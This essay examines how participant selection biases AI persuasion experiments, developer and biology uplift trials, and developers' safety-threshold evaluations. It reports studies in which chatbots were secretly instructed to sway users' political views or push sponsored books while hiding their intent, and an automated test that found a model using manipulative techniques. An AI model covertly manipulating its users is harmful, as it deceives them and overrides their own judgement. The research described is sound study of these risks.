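Suppose a state has a million voters. A chatbot persuades 13% of the people who discuss a policy with it, but only 2% of voters do, so it persuades 2,600 people. An advertisement persuades 3% of the people who see it but reaches half the voters, so it persuades 15,000. In a survey experiment, the chatbot would look more than four times as persuasive as the advertisement.

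Even the figure of 2,600 assumes that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are as persuadable as everyone else. Suppose half the voters follow politics closely. In this half, 3.5% have the conversation, and it persuades 5% of those who do. In the other half, only 0.5% have it, but it persuades 21% of those who do. A survey experiment on a representative sample would still give an average of 13%, and 2% of all voters would still have the conversation. But the chatbot would persuade 875 people in the first half and 525 in the second, or 1,400 in total. People choose whether to have these conversations, so a covariance between participation and persuadability can bias estimates of ordinary use, just as it biases experiments with self-selected participants.

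In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, which also used Prolific, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting voters' attention, the researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with the usual campaign methods. They still saw little immediate danger because campaigns can reach many more people with advertisements than with chatbots. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that newer models outperformed campaign advertisements in two survey experiments. This changes the estimate of how persuasive chatbots are once people talk to them, but it doesn't show how many people would do so.

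### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured both steps. The researchers built a chatbot platform with ChatGPT-like features, such as web search and voice mode, and recruited registered voters by email. After participants had used the platform for four weeks to get accustomed to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks, from August to September 2026.

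In the hidden-persuasion group (1,422 people), the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The control group (1,106 people) used an unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, but their final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about UBI, like those in ordinary survey experiments.

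Velez and colleagues chose UBI to make persuasion easy. Few people have firm views on it, and conversations about jobs, money or automation offer openings to mention it. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to the platform for everyone. The share eventually reached only 60%. The chatbot brought up UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

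The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

Both estimates come from people recruited through the same process, so the choice of participants can't explain the tenfold gap between the estimates. It could still make both estimates wrong for the wider public.

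### Rare exposure explains only part of the gap

The 0.034 SD figure is an intent-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including people who never encountered the message, with everyone assigned to an unmodified one. This is the right comparison for predicting the effect of a company secretly changing its chatbot's instructions, because many of its users would never raise the subject either.

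To find the effect on people who did meet the argument, researchers can't simply compare them with everyone else. People who ask a chatbot about money and work may differ from those who ask about recipes. The complier estimate avoids this by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the increase in exposure that the assignment caused:

complier effect = intent-to-treat effect / increase in the share exposed

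Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.067 SD; the published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068. The calculation assumes that the secret instructions affected attitudes only through conversations containing such an argument, and that being in the group didn't make anyone less likely to have one.

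If these people had moved as much as those in the open conversation, the intent-to-treat effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. Rare exposure therefore explains the drop from 0.36 to 0.18. The further, roughly fivefold drop from 0.18 to 0.034 must come from a smaller effect on each exposed person.

This is probably partly because the hidden messages were so short. The sentences naming UBI came to 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and they appeared while the person was trying to do something else. Repetition didn't seem to make up for this. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would offer. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded.

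People may also have forgotten the message by the time of the survey, whereas the open chat came immediately before the questions. Among respondents who had an opening for UBI within the last 24 hours, the complier estimate was 0.14 SD. This is weak evidence of forgetting, since these respondents weren't a random group, and 0.14 is still well below 0.36.

Another possibility is that people whose conversations offer openings are harder to persuade, but the difference would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If an open conversation moved the exposed 51% by only 0.068 SD, it would have to move the other 49% by about 0.66 SD to produce the average of 0.36 SD.

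An earlier test on the same platform shows that hidden persuasion can work when people discuss the subject at length. The researchers paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media, and secretly instructed it either to present social media as good for mental health or to be balanced. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, though the effect was no longer detectable nine weeks after the instructions ended.

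| Test by Velez and colleagues | Participants | How the subject came up | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion on UBI | Voters using the platform | Only when a conversation offered an opening | 0.034 SD |
| Hidden persuasion on social media | Voters using the platform | The researchers paid people to discuss it | 0.17 SD |
| Open persuasion on UBI | Voters using the platform | Assigned chat in the final survey | 0.36 SD |
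| Persuasion on UBI, separate experiment | Prolific members | Assigned chat | 0.56 or 0.82 SD, depending on the model |

The topics and comparison groups differ, so the table doesn't isolate a single cause. Still, the effect was smallest when participants decided whether the topic came up.

Shopping assistants often have an opening to persuade people, because people ask them for recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book, and secretly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Readers chose a sponsored book 22% of the time with a search engine that ranked those books higher, and 61% of the time with a chatbot told to promote them. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, they chose one 41% of the time.

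The UBI experiment therefore doesn't show that hidden persuasion never works in ordinary use. But the book choices didn't matter much to most participants. More than 60% took a dollar instead of their book when offered the choice. They might have resisted more if they had been choosing a car or a pension.

### Who stayed in the field experiment

The field experiment made exposure more realistic, but its participants were still a selected group. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About one in 700 started the first survey, and fewer than one in 1,500 reached randomisation. Voter files show how the group changed between invitation and randomisation.

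| | Invited | Started the first survey | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.97 million | 7,099 | 3,160 |
| Registered Democrats | 43% | 49% | 52% |
| Registered Republicans | 26% | 18% | 16% |
| Voted in 2022 | 46% | 55% | 61% |
| Black voters (Florida only) | 11% | 8% | 6% |

Selection began before the first email, since the researchers could invite only people with an email address on file. They also left out nearly everyone with a Yahoo address because of delivery problems. Those who responded had to be willing to try an unfamiliar chatbot for months. Some probably joined for the money and others out of interest in AI, but the voter files can't show how many had each motive.

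The researchers then kept only people who had completed some of the early tasks and surveys, including at least one of the latest two, and who were still reachable. Of the 4,423 people who enrolled, 3,196 met these criteria. People who found the chatbot annoying or untrustworthy were probably more likely to drop out. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 before the experiment began, but unhappy users leaving may have contributed to the rise, because each week's average covers only the people who answered that week.

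These losses could bias the persuasion estimate in either direction. Hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.060 SD among people who trusted the platform and 0.021 SD among those who didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, losing distrustful users raised the estimate. But the participants also voted more than most people, and politically engaged people tend to have firmer opinions, which could have lowered it.

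Participants also earned $4 for each of the eight weeks in which they had at least ten conversations, which probably gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them than it would have had with unpaid users. The consent form warned that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more cautious. About 81% of each group completed the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison between groups.

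### Why the Prolific experiment found larger effects

Before launching the platform, Velez and colleagues tested its two AI models on 1,000 Prolific members. A single conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. The open conversation in the field experiment moved voters by 0.36 SD. This may be because panel members are easier to persuade than voters recruited by email, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

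In the Prolific experiment, the choice of model changed the effect by about 0.26 SD, more than the 0.20 SD gap between DeepSeek's result and the voters' result. Velez and colleagues don't name the model used for the chat in the final survey. If it was DeepSeek, the gap is only just larger than chance would usually produce, given the published margins of error. If it was Claude, the gap is 0.46 SD, which is far too large to be due to chance.

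A different mix of opinions on UBI could explain only a little of the difference between the Prolific participants and the voters. The open conversation moved voters who supported UBI by 0.42 SD and those who opposed it by 0.22 SD. Even if every Prolific participant had been a supporter, giving the voters the same mix would have raised their average only from 0.36 to 0.42 SD.

The procedure may explain more, because by the final survey the voters had answered a question about UBI almost every week for two months. Repeating an answer can make people more attached to it, or at least help them remember it. The Prolific members had not been through this repetition. If their opinions also varied less, the effects on them would look larger when measured in standard deviations.

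So the comparison can't show how much more persuadable panel members are. If differences between the participants explained the entire gap, the Prolific estimates would be 1.6 to 2.3 times too high for the voters. That would be a serious error, and larger than the usual gap between samples in older survey experiments, where results mostly carried over. But it would be much smaller than the tenfold gap between an assigned conversation and eight weeks of use by the same kind of people.

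Researchers could measure the difference between samples by giving voters and panel members the same chat with the same model in the same week, before repeatedly asking either group about the topic.

### Letting participants choose

Survey experiments can also let some participants choose what to discuss. Suppose researchers randomly assign participants to three groups. One must discuss a tax with a persuasive chatbot, another must discuss films, and the third may choose either subject. Afterwards, average support for the tax is 59 in the tax group, 50 in the film group and 50.8 in the choice group, where 20% chose to discuss the tax.

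The group with a choice differs from the film group by 0.8 points, only because a fifth of its members discussed the tax. Dividing 0.8 by 0.20, as in the complier estimate, gives an effect of 4 points on those members. The assigned groups show an average effect of 9 points across everyone, so the effect on people who chose not to discuss the tax must be about 10 points.

In this example, the people the chatbot could persuade most easily would rather talk about films. An ordinary survey experiment would correctly find an effect of 9 points, but when people can choose the topic, average support rises by only 0.8 points.

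The design needs a large sample because dividing by a small share also magnifies the error. If the difference of 0.8 has a margin of error of 1 point, the estimate of 4 has a margin of 5 points. Knox and colleagues (2019) developed a version in which participants first state which option they prefer. Researchers can then compare the effect on people who wanted the assigned material with the effect on people who didn't, and calculate bounds on these effects that allow for people who say they prefer one option but choose another.

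The method also assumes that people respond to a conversation the same way whether or not they chose it. Someone who has just asked to hear about a tax may listen more patiently than someone assigned to the same chat. A choice between two paid conversations is also still very different from everyday use, where most people can close the window and have neither.

### People who may be more persuadable

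Some people missing from these studies may be easier to persuade than the participants. Both sets of British experiments required fluent English, and the first also had a writing test. These requirements exclude people who struggle to read an argument critically, although such people may also find a long, fact-filled message less convincing. The field experiment left out unregistered adults and had disproportionately few people who rarely vote. Many people in both groups probably have weaker political opinions.

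Vulnerable people could matter more, and they may be the least likely to take part, as with the phishing test on older volunteers. A lonely or distressed person who talks to a chatbot for hours every day and trusts it like a friend is also more exposed than a typical participant. In the earlier example of politically engaged voters, people who received more messages were harder to persuade. Among heavily dependent users, greater exposure and greater trust could reinforce each other. Akbulut and colleagues leave tests of manipulation aimed at vulnerable people to future research.

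An average can hide a small vulnerable group even if the study includes it. Suppose 5% of users would move by 0.6 SD and the other 95% by 0.07 SD. The overall average would be just under 0.10 SD. A study that missed the vulnerable group would report 0.07 SD, only slightly less, despite leaving out the people who are affected more than eight times as strongly as everyone else.

Nobody has shown that dependent users are this persuadable. In the field experiment, effects were larger among people who had used the platform most beforehand, but most differences between subgroups were too uncertain to interpret. Testing harmful persuasion on people in distress would be unethical, but researchers could ask a chatbot's existing users to share past conversations and compare how often heavy and light users receive one-sided advice. This would measure only exposure to such advice, and the users who agreed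 to share would again be self-selected.

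## Trials of AI assistance: who accepts working without AI

An uplift trial is a randomised trial that measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Everyone who joins has to accept that they may be randomly assigned to the control group, which works without AI. Some people now use AI all day, and they would give up much more than the control group in a persuasion experiment, which only misses a chat that nobody had asked for. The people who benefit most from AI therefore have the most reason not to join.

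Researchers can randomise people, so that half of the participants work without AI for the whole trial, or tasks, so that every participant has to do about half of their tasks without it.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomised tasks in a trial with software developers between February and June 2025. The researchers recruited 16 developers, partly through their own professional networks and partly by contacting active contributors to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

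Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were listed beforehand, a developer with AI couldn't seem to have done more by splitting one job into three. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

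Over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

The sample is small, at sixteen people, but each of them worked in both conditions, so the result doesn't depend on which group happened to get the faster developers. It may not apply as well to other people, because someone who has spent five years on a project already knows much of what an AI tool could tell them. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show AI to be useless in other settings.

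### The follow-up trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new group came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Together, the 57 developers contributed more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the early-2025 trial | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
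| 10 who returned for the follow-up | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new to the follow-up | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it in the first trial, and 82 minutes with it for the developers who returned for the second. The size of this change is uncertain because both of the second trial's confidence intervals include zero effect. Some of the change may also come from who agreed to return, since the 10 returning developers were not a random subset of the original 16.

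In February 2026, METR (2026) called these data an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping developers, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part. They didn't want to do half their work without AI, so the trial lacked the people who expected the most from it. One of the original developers, invited to return, felt torn between helping to update the evidence and continuing to use AI.

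When METR surveyed the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks held back could be much smaller. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if, after random assignment, they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This biases the comparison, as uneven dropout does in a persuasion experiment. Suppose a developer has to do two tasks without AI, one taking an hour and the other nine, and gives up on the long one. The average time without AI falls from five hours to one, which makes AI look less useful than it was.

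The pay cut probably made all of this worse, although METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. For the developer in the 2-hour example, drawing "no AI" would mean 18 extra hours of work. METR would have paid $2,700 for those hours at the old rate and $900 at the new one. Someone with a busy job might do the extra work for $2,700 but not for $900.

Timing the work had also become harder. Some developers now left an AI agent running and did something unrelated while they waited, so it was unclear how many minutes to record for the first task.

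### How withheld tasks shrink the speedup

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes without AI. With AI, eight of them would take 54 minutes each and the other two would take 12 minutes each.

| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 600 minutes | 456 minutes | 24% |
| The eight tasks submitted | 480 minutes | 432 minutes | 10% |

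If the developer submits all ten tasks, the trial will measure a reduction of about 24%, allowing for chance variation. But the two tasks that AI helps with most are also the most annoying to do by hand. If the developer leaves them out, the trial will measure a reduction of 10%. This is the covariance bias described earlier, with tasks in place of people.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. This is plausible because developers who did not want to work without AI had a reason to stay away or hold back tasks, while sceptics could join the trial and ignore AI even when it was allowed.

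However, developers choose tasks by how much they expect AI to help, and their expectations can be wrong. In the first trial, they expected AI to save time, but they took longer with it. If their guesses about which tasks AI would help with were no better than chance, withholding the tasks that seemed most promising would hardly bias the result.

An outside analyst tested this using METR's published follow-up data and found an overall time saving of about 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers can partly tell which tasks AI will help with, which supports METR's argument. But the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after seeing that it gave a larger difference than others, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, with half of the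 tasks and developers missing, the estimated saving was only about 20%.

That figure assumes that the missing tasks resemble the most promising ones in the data. The trial may contain very few jobs that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, a saving of 90%. Still, how much such jobs could raise the overall saving depends on their share of the work. If a quarter of developers' work, measured by how long it would take without AI, never entered the trial, and AI halves the time for that quarter and saves 6% on the rest, the overall saving is 17%. Even if AI did the missing quarter in no time, the saving would be under 30%. For AI to have halved these developers' total working time, at least 47% of their work would have to be missing from the trial. METR believes that the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, so a moderate underestimate seems more likely than a huge one, at least for the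 kind of people who joined.

The first trial may have had the same problem in a milder form. In the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping some important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI. The 19% slowdown could therefore somewhat understate AI's usefulness as well. If withholding became more common between the two trials, as METR believes, AI's usefulness improved more than the change from +19% to −18% suggests.

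"Lower bound" here describes only the direction of the bias, and chance could still have made either estimate too favourable to AI. The bound also depends on which tasks are counted. In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for code but not for documents, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pieces of code.

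The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33% (8/6). The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50% (12/8). If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in the value of the work lies between the two. The gap between the two measures widens as AI gets better at some tasks, because people start doing things they would never have bothered with. Some developers in the follow-up trial said they now attempted different kinds of tasks. A trial can therefore underestimate the time saved on everything developers now do with AI and still overestimate how much more valuable their work has become.

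### Six ways to redesign the trial

METR listed six alternatives. None of them removes every kind of selection.

| Option | What it improves | What it worsens or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept a few days without AI and follow the rules | People who refuse at any price are still missing, and a few days may not be typical |
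| Data on ordinary AI use | Includes people who would refuse a trial | Has no control group, and people use AI where they expect it to work |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and nobody has to give up AI | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| The same fixed tasks for everyone | Developers can't hold back tasks | The tasks are less realistic, and developers can still decline to join |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No human participants to select | Doesn't measure how much people gain |
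| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | Half of the developers must do everything without AI, so more will refuse |

The last option also needs more participants, because each developer works in only one condition and the researchers have to separate AI's effect from the large differences between people. When each developer works in both conditions, the researchers can compare the same person's speed with and without AI, even if that person is slow in both.

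The case for higher pay is the clearest, because it addresses the reason people refuse. METR could also use pay to test for selection effects. It could randomly offer developers $50 or $150 an hour, as Norway's statistics agency varied its prizes, and see whether the better-paid group joins more often, submits different tasks and shows a larger speedup. But someone who can do a day's work in an hour with AI will be expensive to persuade, and increasingly so as AI improves.

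METR has already tried some of the alternatives. Also in February 2026, it published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, a coding agent (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff spent gave a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. For comparison, a time saving of 18% corresponds to a factor of 1.2.

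The selection here runs in the opposite direction, because staff gave Claude Code the tasks they expected it to do well, which trial participants tended to hold back. METR therefore treats the resulting factors as a soft upper bound. For one staff member, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work they wouldn't have done without it. The time-estimating model was also rough, and METR had only 34 human estimates to check it against. The trial and the transcripts cover different people, and together they leave a very wide range.

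In May 2026, METR (2026) reported a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave median answers of between 1.4 and 2 times. A survey can include people who would never join a trial that required working without AI, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

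METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, which may have made them more realistic or just more cautious. The highest claims look doubtful, since seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more, and in the two cases where METR could see the work, it was confident they had overstated the gain. The survey is better evidence of what technical workers believe than of how much AI helps them, and it can't replace a randomised control group.

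### Novices in a laboratory

A control group should be easier to recruit when participants have never done the work, because they have no habit of using AI for it. This applies to trials of whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, a question that also comes up in developers' risk reports. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

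The team advertised around Boston at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Applicants had to be adults with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and be free for 39 four-hour sessions. The team excluded anyone who refused random assignment to a group. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

The trial had 153 participants, 81% of them undergraduates. Half studied biological sciences and another third studied other sciences, technology, engineering or mathematics. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The trial then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked alone on five tasks, using harmless materials, without instructions or help from staff. Three of the tasks formed the core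 of the workflow.

Dropout was modest and even, with 64 people in each group attending at least 35 sessions. The main analysis counted the other 25 as not having finished, which keeps the random groups intact. Both groups reported similar levels of effort throughout, so the control group doesn't seem to have given up out of disappointment. Only four people in the control group admitted to using AI for the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

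AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. The largest gap in completion was on a core task that 69% completed with AI and 55% without, and even this gap could be due to chance.

Nine successes are too few to rule out an important effect. When planning the trial, the team assumed that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the three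 core tasks together in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The evidence therefore counts against a fivefold improvement but is compatible with a doubling or with no benefit.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on written and coding tasks, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The effect was larger probably mainly because a chatbot can answer a written question directly but can't perform physical tasks.

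The participants' backgrounds and pay may also have increased the measured gain from AI. Some already had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which would help them get more out of AI. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Employees are less likely than volunteers to refuse to work without AI, but they also have little reason to struggle through a hard question without it. Low effort in the control condition could therefore have made the gain from AI look larger.

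### Paid novices and the people of concern

The laboratory trial is useful for safety only if its results are informative about people who want to cause harm. No one can recruit those people, and participants could differ from them in ways that bias the result in either direction.

Participants were probably more able than the average untrained person. They scored about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning (mean 100, SD 15), but only 127 of them took it, at the end of the study, so the figure mostly describes those who stayed. People with higher scores were more likely to complete the core task that had success rates of 69% with AI and 55% without. If that relationship holds further down the scale, people of average reasoning ability would complete the task somewhat under 40% of the time without AI and a little over 50% of the time with it, so AI's advantage would stay about the same size.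 Hong and colleagues found no sign that this advantage varied with reasoning ability, although they had too few people to rule it out.

Participants also had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They worked openly in a fully equipped laboratory with the necessary materials, which raises success rates in both groups. The developers' safety filters were also switched off, which may make AI look more helpful to an attacker than the public version would be.

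Persistence has the opposite effect. Participants stopped after 156 hours of laboratory time, and the rules barred them from studying the subject at home or asking anyone for advice. They were diligent, attending 37 of 39 sessions on average, but they were students earning money over the summer. A committed attacker could spend years on the work, recruit someone with training and learn which AI tools are best. Participants who used AI more didn't do detectably better, so more hours with a chatbot may not be enough, but no participant had a strong personal reason to master the tool.

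Repeated attempts can increase the absolute benefit of AI while reducing its relative benefit. Suppose an eight-week attempt succeeds 6% of the time without AI and 8% with it, which is close to the 1.3-fold improvement that the team's statistical model suggests for the core tasks. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 46% without AI and 57% with it. The ratio falls slightly, from 1.33 to 1.23, but the difference grows from 2 percentage points to more than 10. An effect too small for the trial to detect could therefore matter a lot if many people try, or if a few keep trying.

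Excluding people who refused randomisation could also hide some of AI's benefit. Someone who already relies on AI for everything may be unwilling to risk eight weeks in the group without it, and may also be unusually good at getting help from it. This was probably a small problem in mid-2025, but the developer trials suggest it will grow.

The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't make a very large difference to an average novice working alone for eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the most capable or determined people, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst case. Models have also improved a great deal since. Active Site plans to repeat the trial and sees room to test people with other levels of skill, such as PhD students. Letting participants work in teams, study at home and take several months would make their situation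 more like a determined attacker's, but it would also require people willing to spend those months without AI.

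## How safety thresholds use these studies

Several AI developers have published policies that commit them to act if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. Persuasion experiments and uplift trials supply part of the evidence on whether a model has reached that point. A developer may release a dangerous model without extra safeguards if selection makes a result too low, or spend months guarding against a harmless one if selection makes it too high.

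### From a scenario to a decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from scenarios in which a model contributes to severe harm, for instance by helping someone manipulate people on a large scale. The company derives critical capability levels from these scenarios, each defined as the minimum ability a model would need for the harm to become possible.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the level for harmful manipulation in the third version of the framework, published in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company kept this definition in version 3.1, from April 2026, and still describes the level as exploratory because research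 on harmful manipulation is at an early stage.

The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level, which should warn it that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. It can base the threshold on test results, expert judgement or other information. The gap between the two is a safety buffer. If models are improving too fast for the buffer to be adequate, the company may test more often or move the threshold.

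When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse. But if the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may change the threshold instead. Before releasing a model that has reached the critical level, the company needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

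For example, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, crossed the alert threshold for hacking by solving 11 of 12 hard security challenges. Google then gave it 13 harder and more realistic challenges. It solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

Unlike those two tests, a test of manipulation needs human participants. Even a perfect experiment would measure only how much a model changes beliefs and behaviour, while the critical level also depends on how much harm follows. The company's experts have to judge that harm, which depends on how many people the model reaches and what those people do next.

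### The manipulation test of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind tested manipulation on 610 Prolific members in the UK for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), using much the same method as Akbulut and colleagues. 421 participants talked with a chatbot instructed to manipulate them, and 189 read flashcards. Participants rated their opinions before and after, and the researchers measured whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. The researchers expressed the result as an odds ratio, the odds of a change in the chatbot group divided by the odds in the flashcard group.

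Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro were both significantly more effective than the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly. The company said the results did not come near the alert threshold.

The report doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't check whether the gap was wide enough to allow for an unrepresentative sample. It also leaves out the topics participants discussed, their ages and experience with chatbots, and which high-stakes contexts the company meant.

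The comparison between the two models is weak evidence that manipulation had stopped improving. If about half of the people who talked with the older model signed a petition, even a study with 421 people per model would miss a five-point improvement about 70% of the time. A separate automated test found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company saw no sign that this made Gemini 3 Pro more effective, but the human study was too small to rule out a modest gain.

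To assess biological risk, the company also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, along with multiple-choice questions and red-teaming by experts. The trial had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A trial that takes months will often test an older model than the one awaiting release, so its result can be outdated as well as unrepresentative.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that two later models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had not reached any of the framework's levels either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

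### OpenAI's persuasion rating

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, rated the model's persuasion risk as borderline medium on a scale from low to critical. It rated all the other categories low, so persuasion alone raised the overall rating to medium, which still allowed release.

The rating came from tests with human participants. In the text test, people read AI-written articles or talked with chatbots about political topics, and OpenAI compared how much their opinions changed with the change produced by professional writers' articles. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons. That is weak evidence for a higher rating, since two equally persuasive writers would each win about six. In the voice test, which had more than 3,800 participants, conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person, and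 OpenAI rated voice as low risk.

The voice test included only people in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race easily. This was a sensible precaution against influencing an election, but it excluded voters in closely contested states, where persuasion could matter most. Those voters had probably also heard more campaign messages, which may have made them harder to persuade.

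In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks in this way. Its revised framework focuses on risks that meet several criteria, including being measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The company said it would handle persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

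Critics quoted in *Fortune* at the time disagreed. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, argued that the change ignored context because persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive.

Unlike a panel study, a misuse investigation covers the company's actual users, including those who would never take a survey. But it can start only after release, and it depends on someone noticing the misuse. Radsch's objection is a good argument for testing before release, although the usual tests wouldn't fully answer it because children can't join Prolific.

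Other policies vary in how they treat manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities xAI assesses under its framework. Anthropic's October 2024 policy acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments, on the grounds that the capability was not yet well enough understood. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as one of four risks signatories must assess, and METR (2025) included the same four in a template developers can adapt.

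The EU code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results should hold outside the test. In human studies, this requirement should apply to the choice of participants. A developer that relies on a paid panel should at least explain why it expects the panel's members to respond like its users.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

A company can compare a new model with an older one, or compare the new model's effect with a fixed cut-off. Selection affects these two comparisons differently.

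Suppose a model shifts opinions in the population by τ points and shifts opinions in the panel by k × τ. If panel members are harder to persuade than other people, k is less than 1. For an old model A and a new model B, the ratio of the effects measured in the panel is

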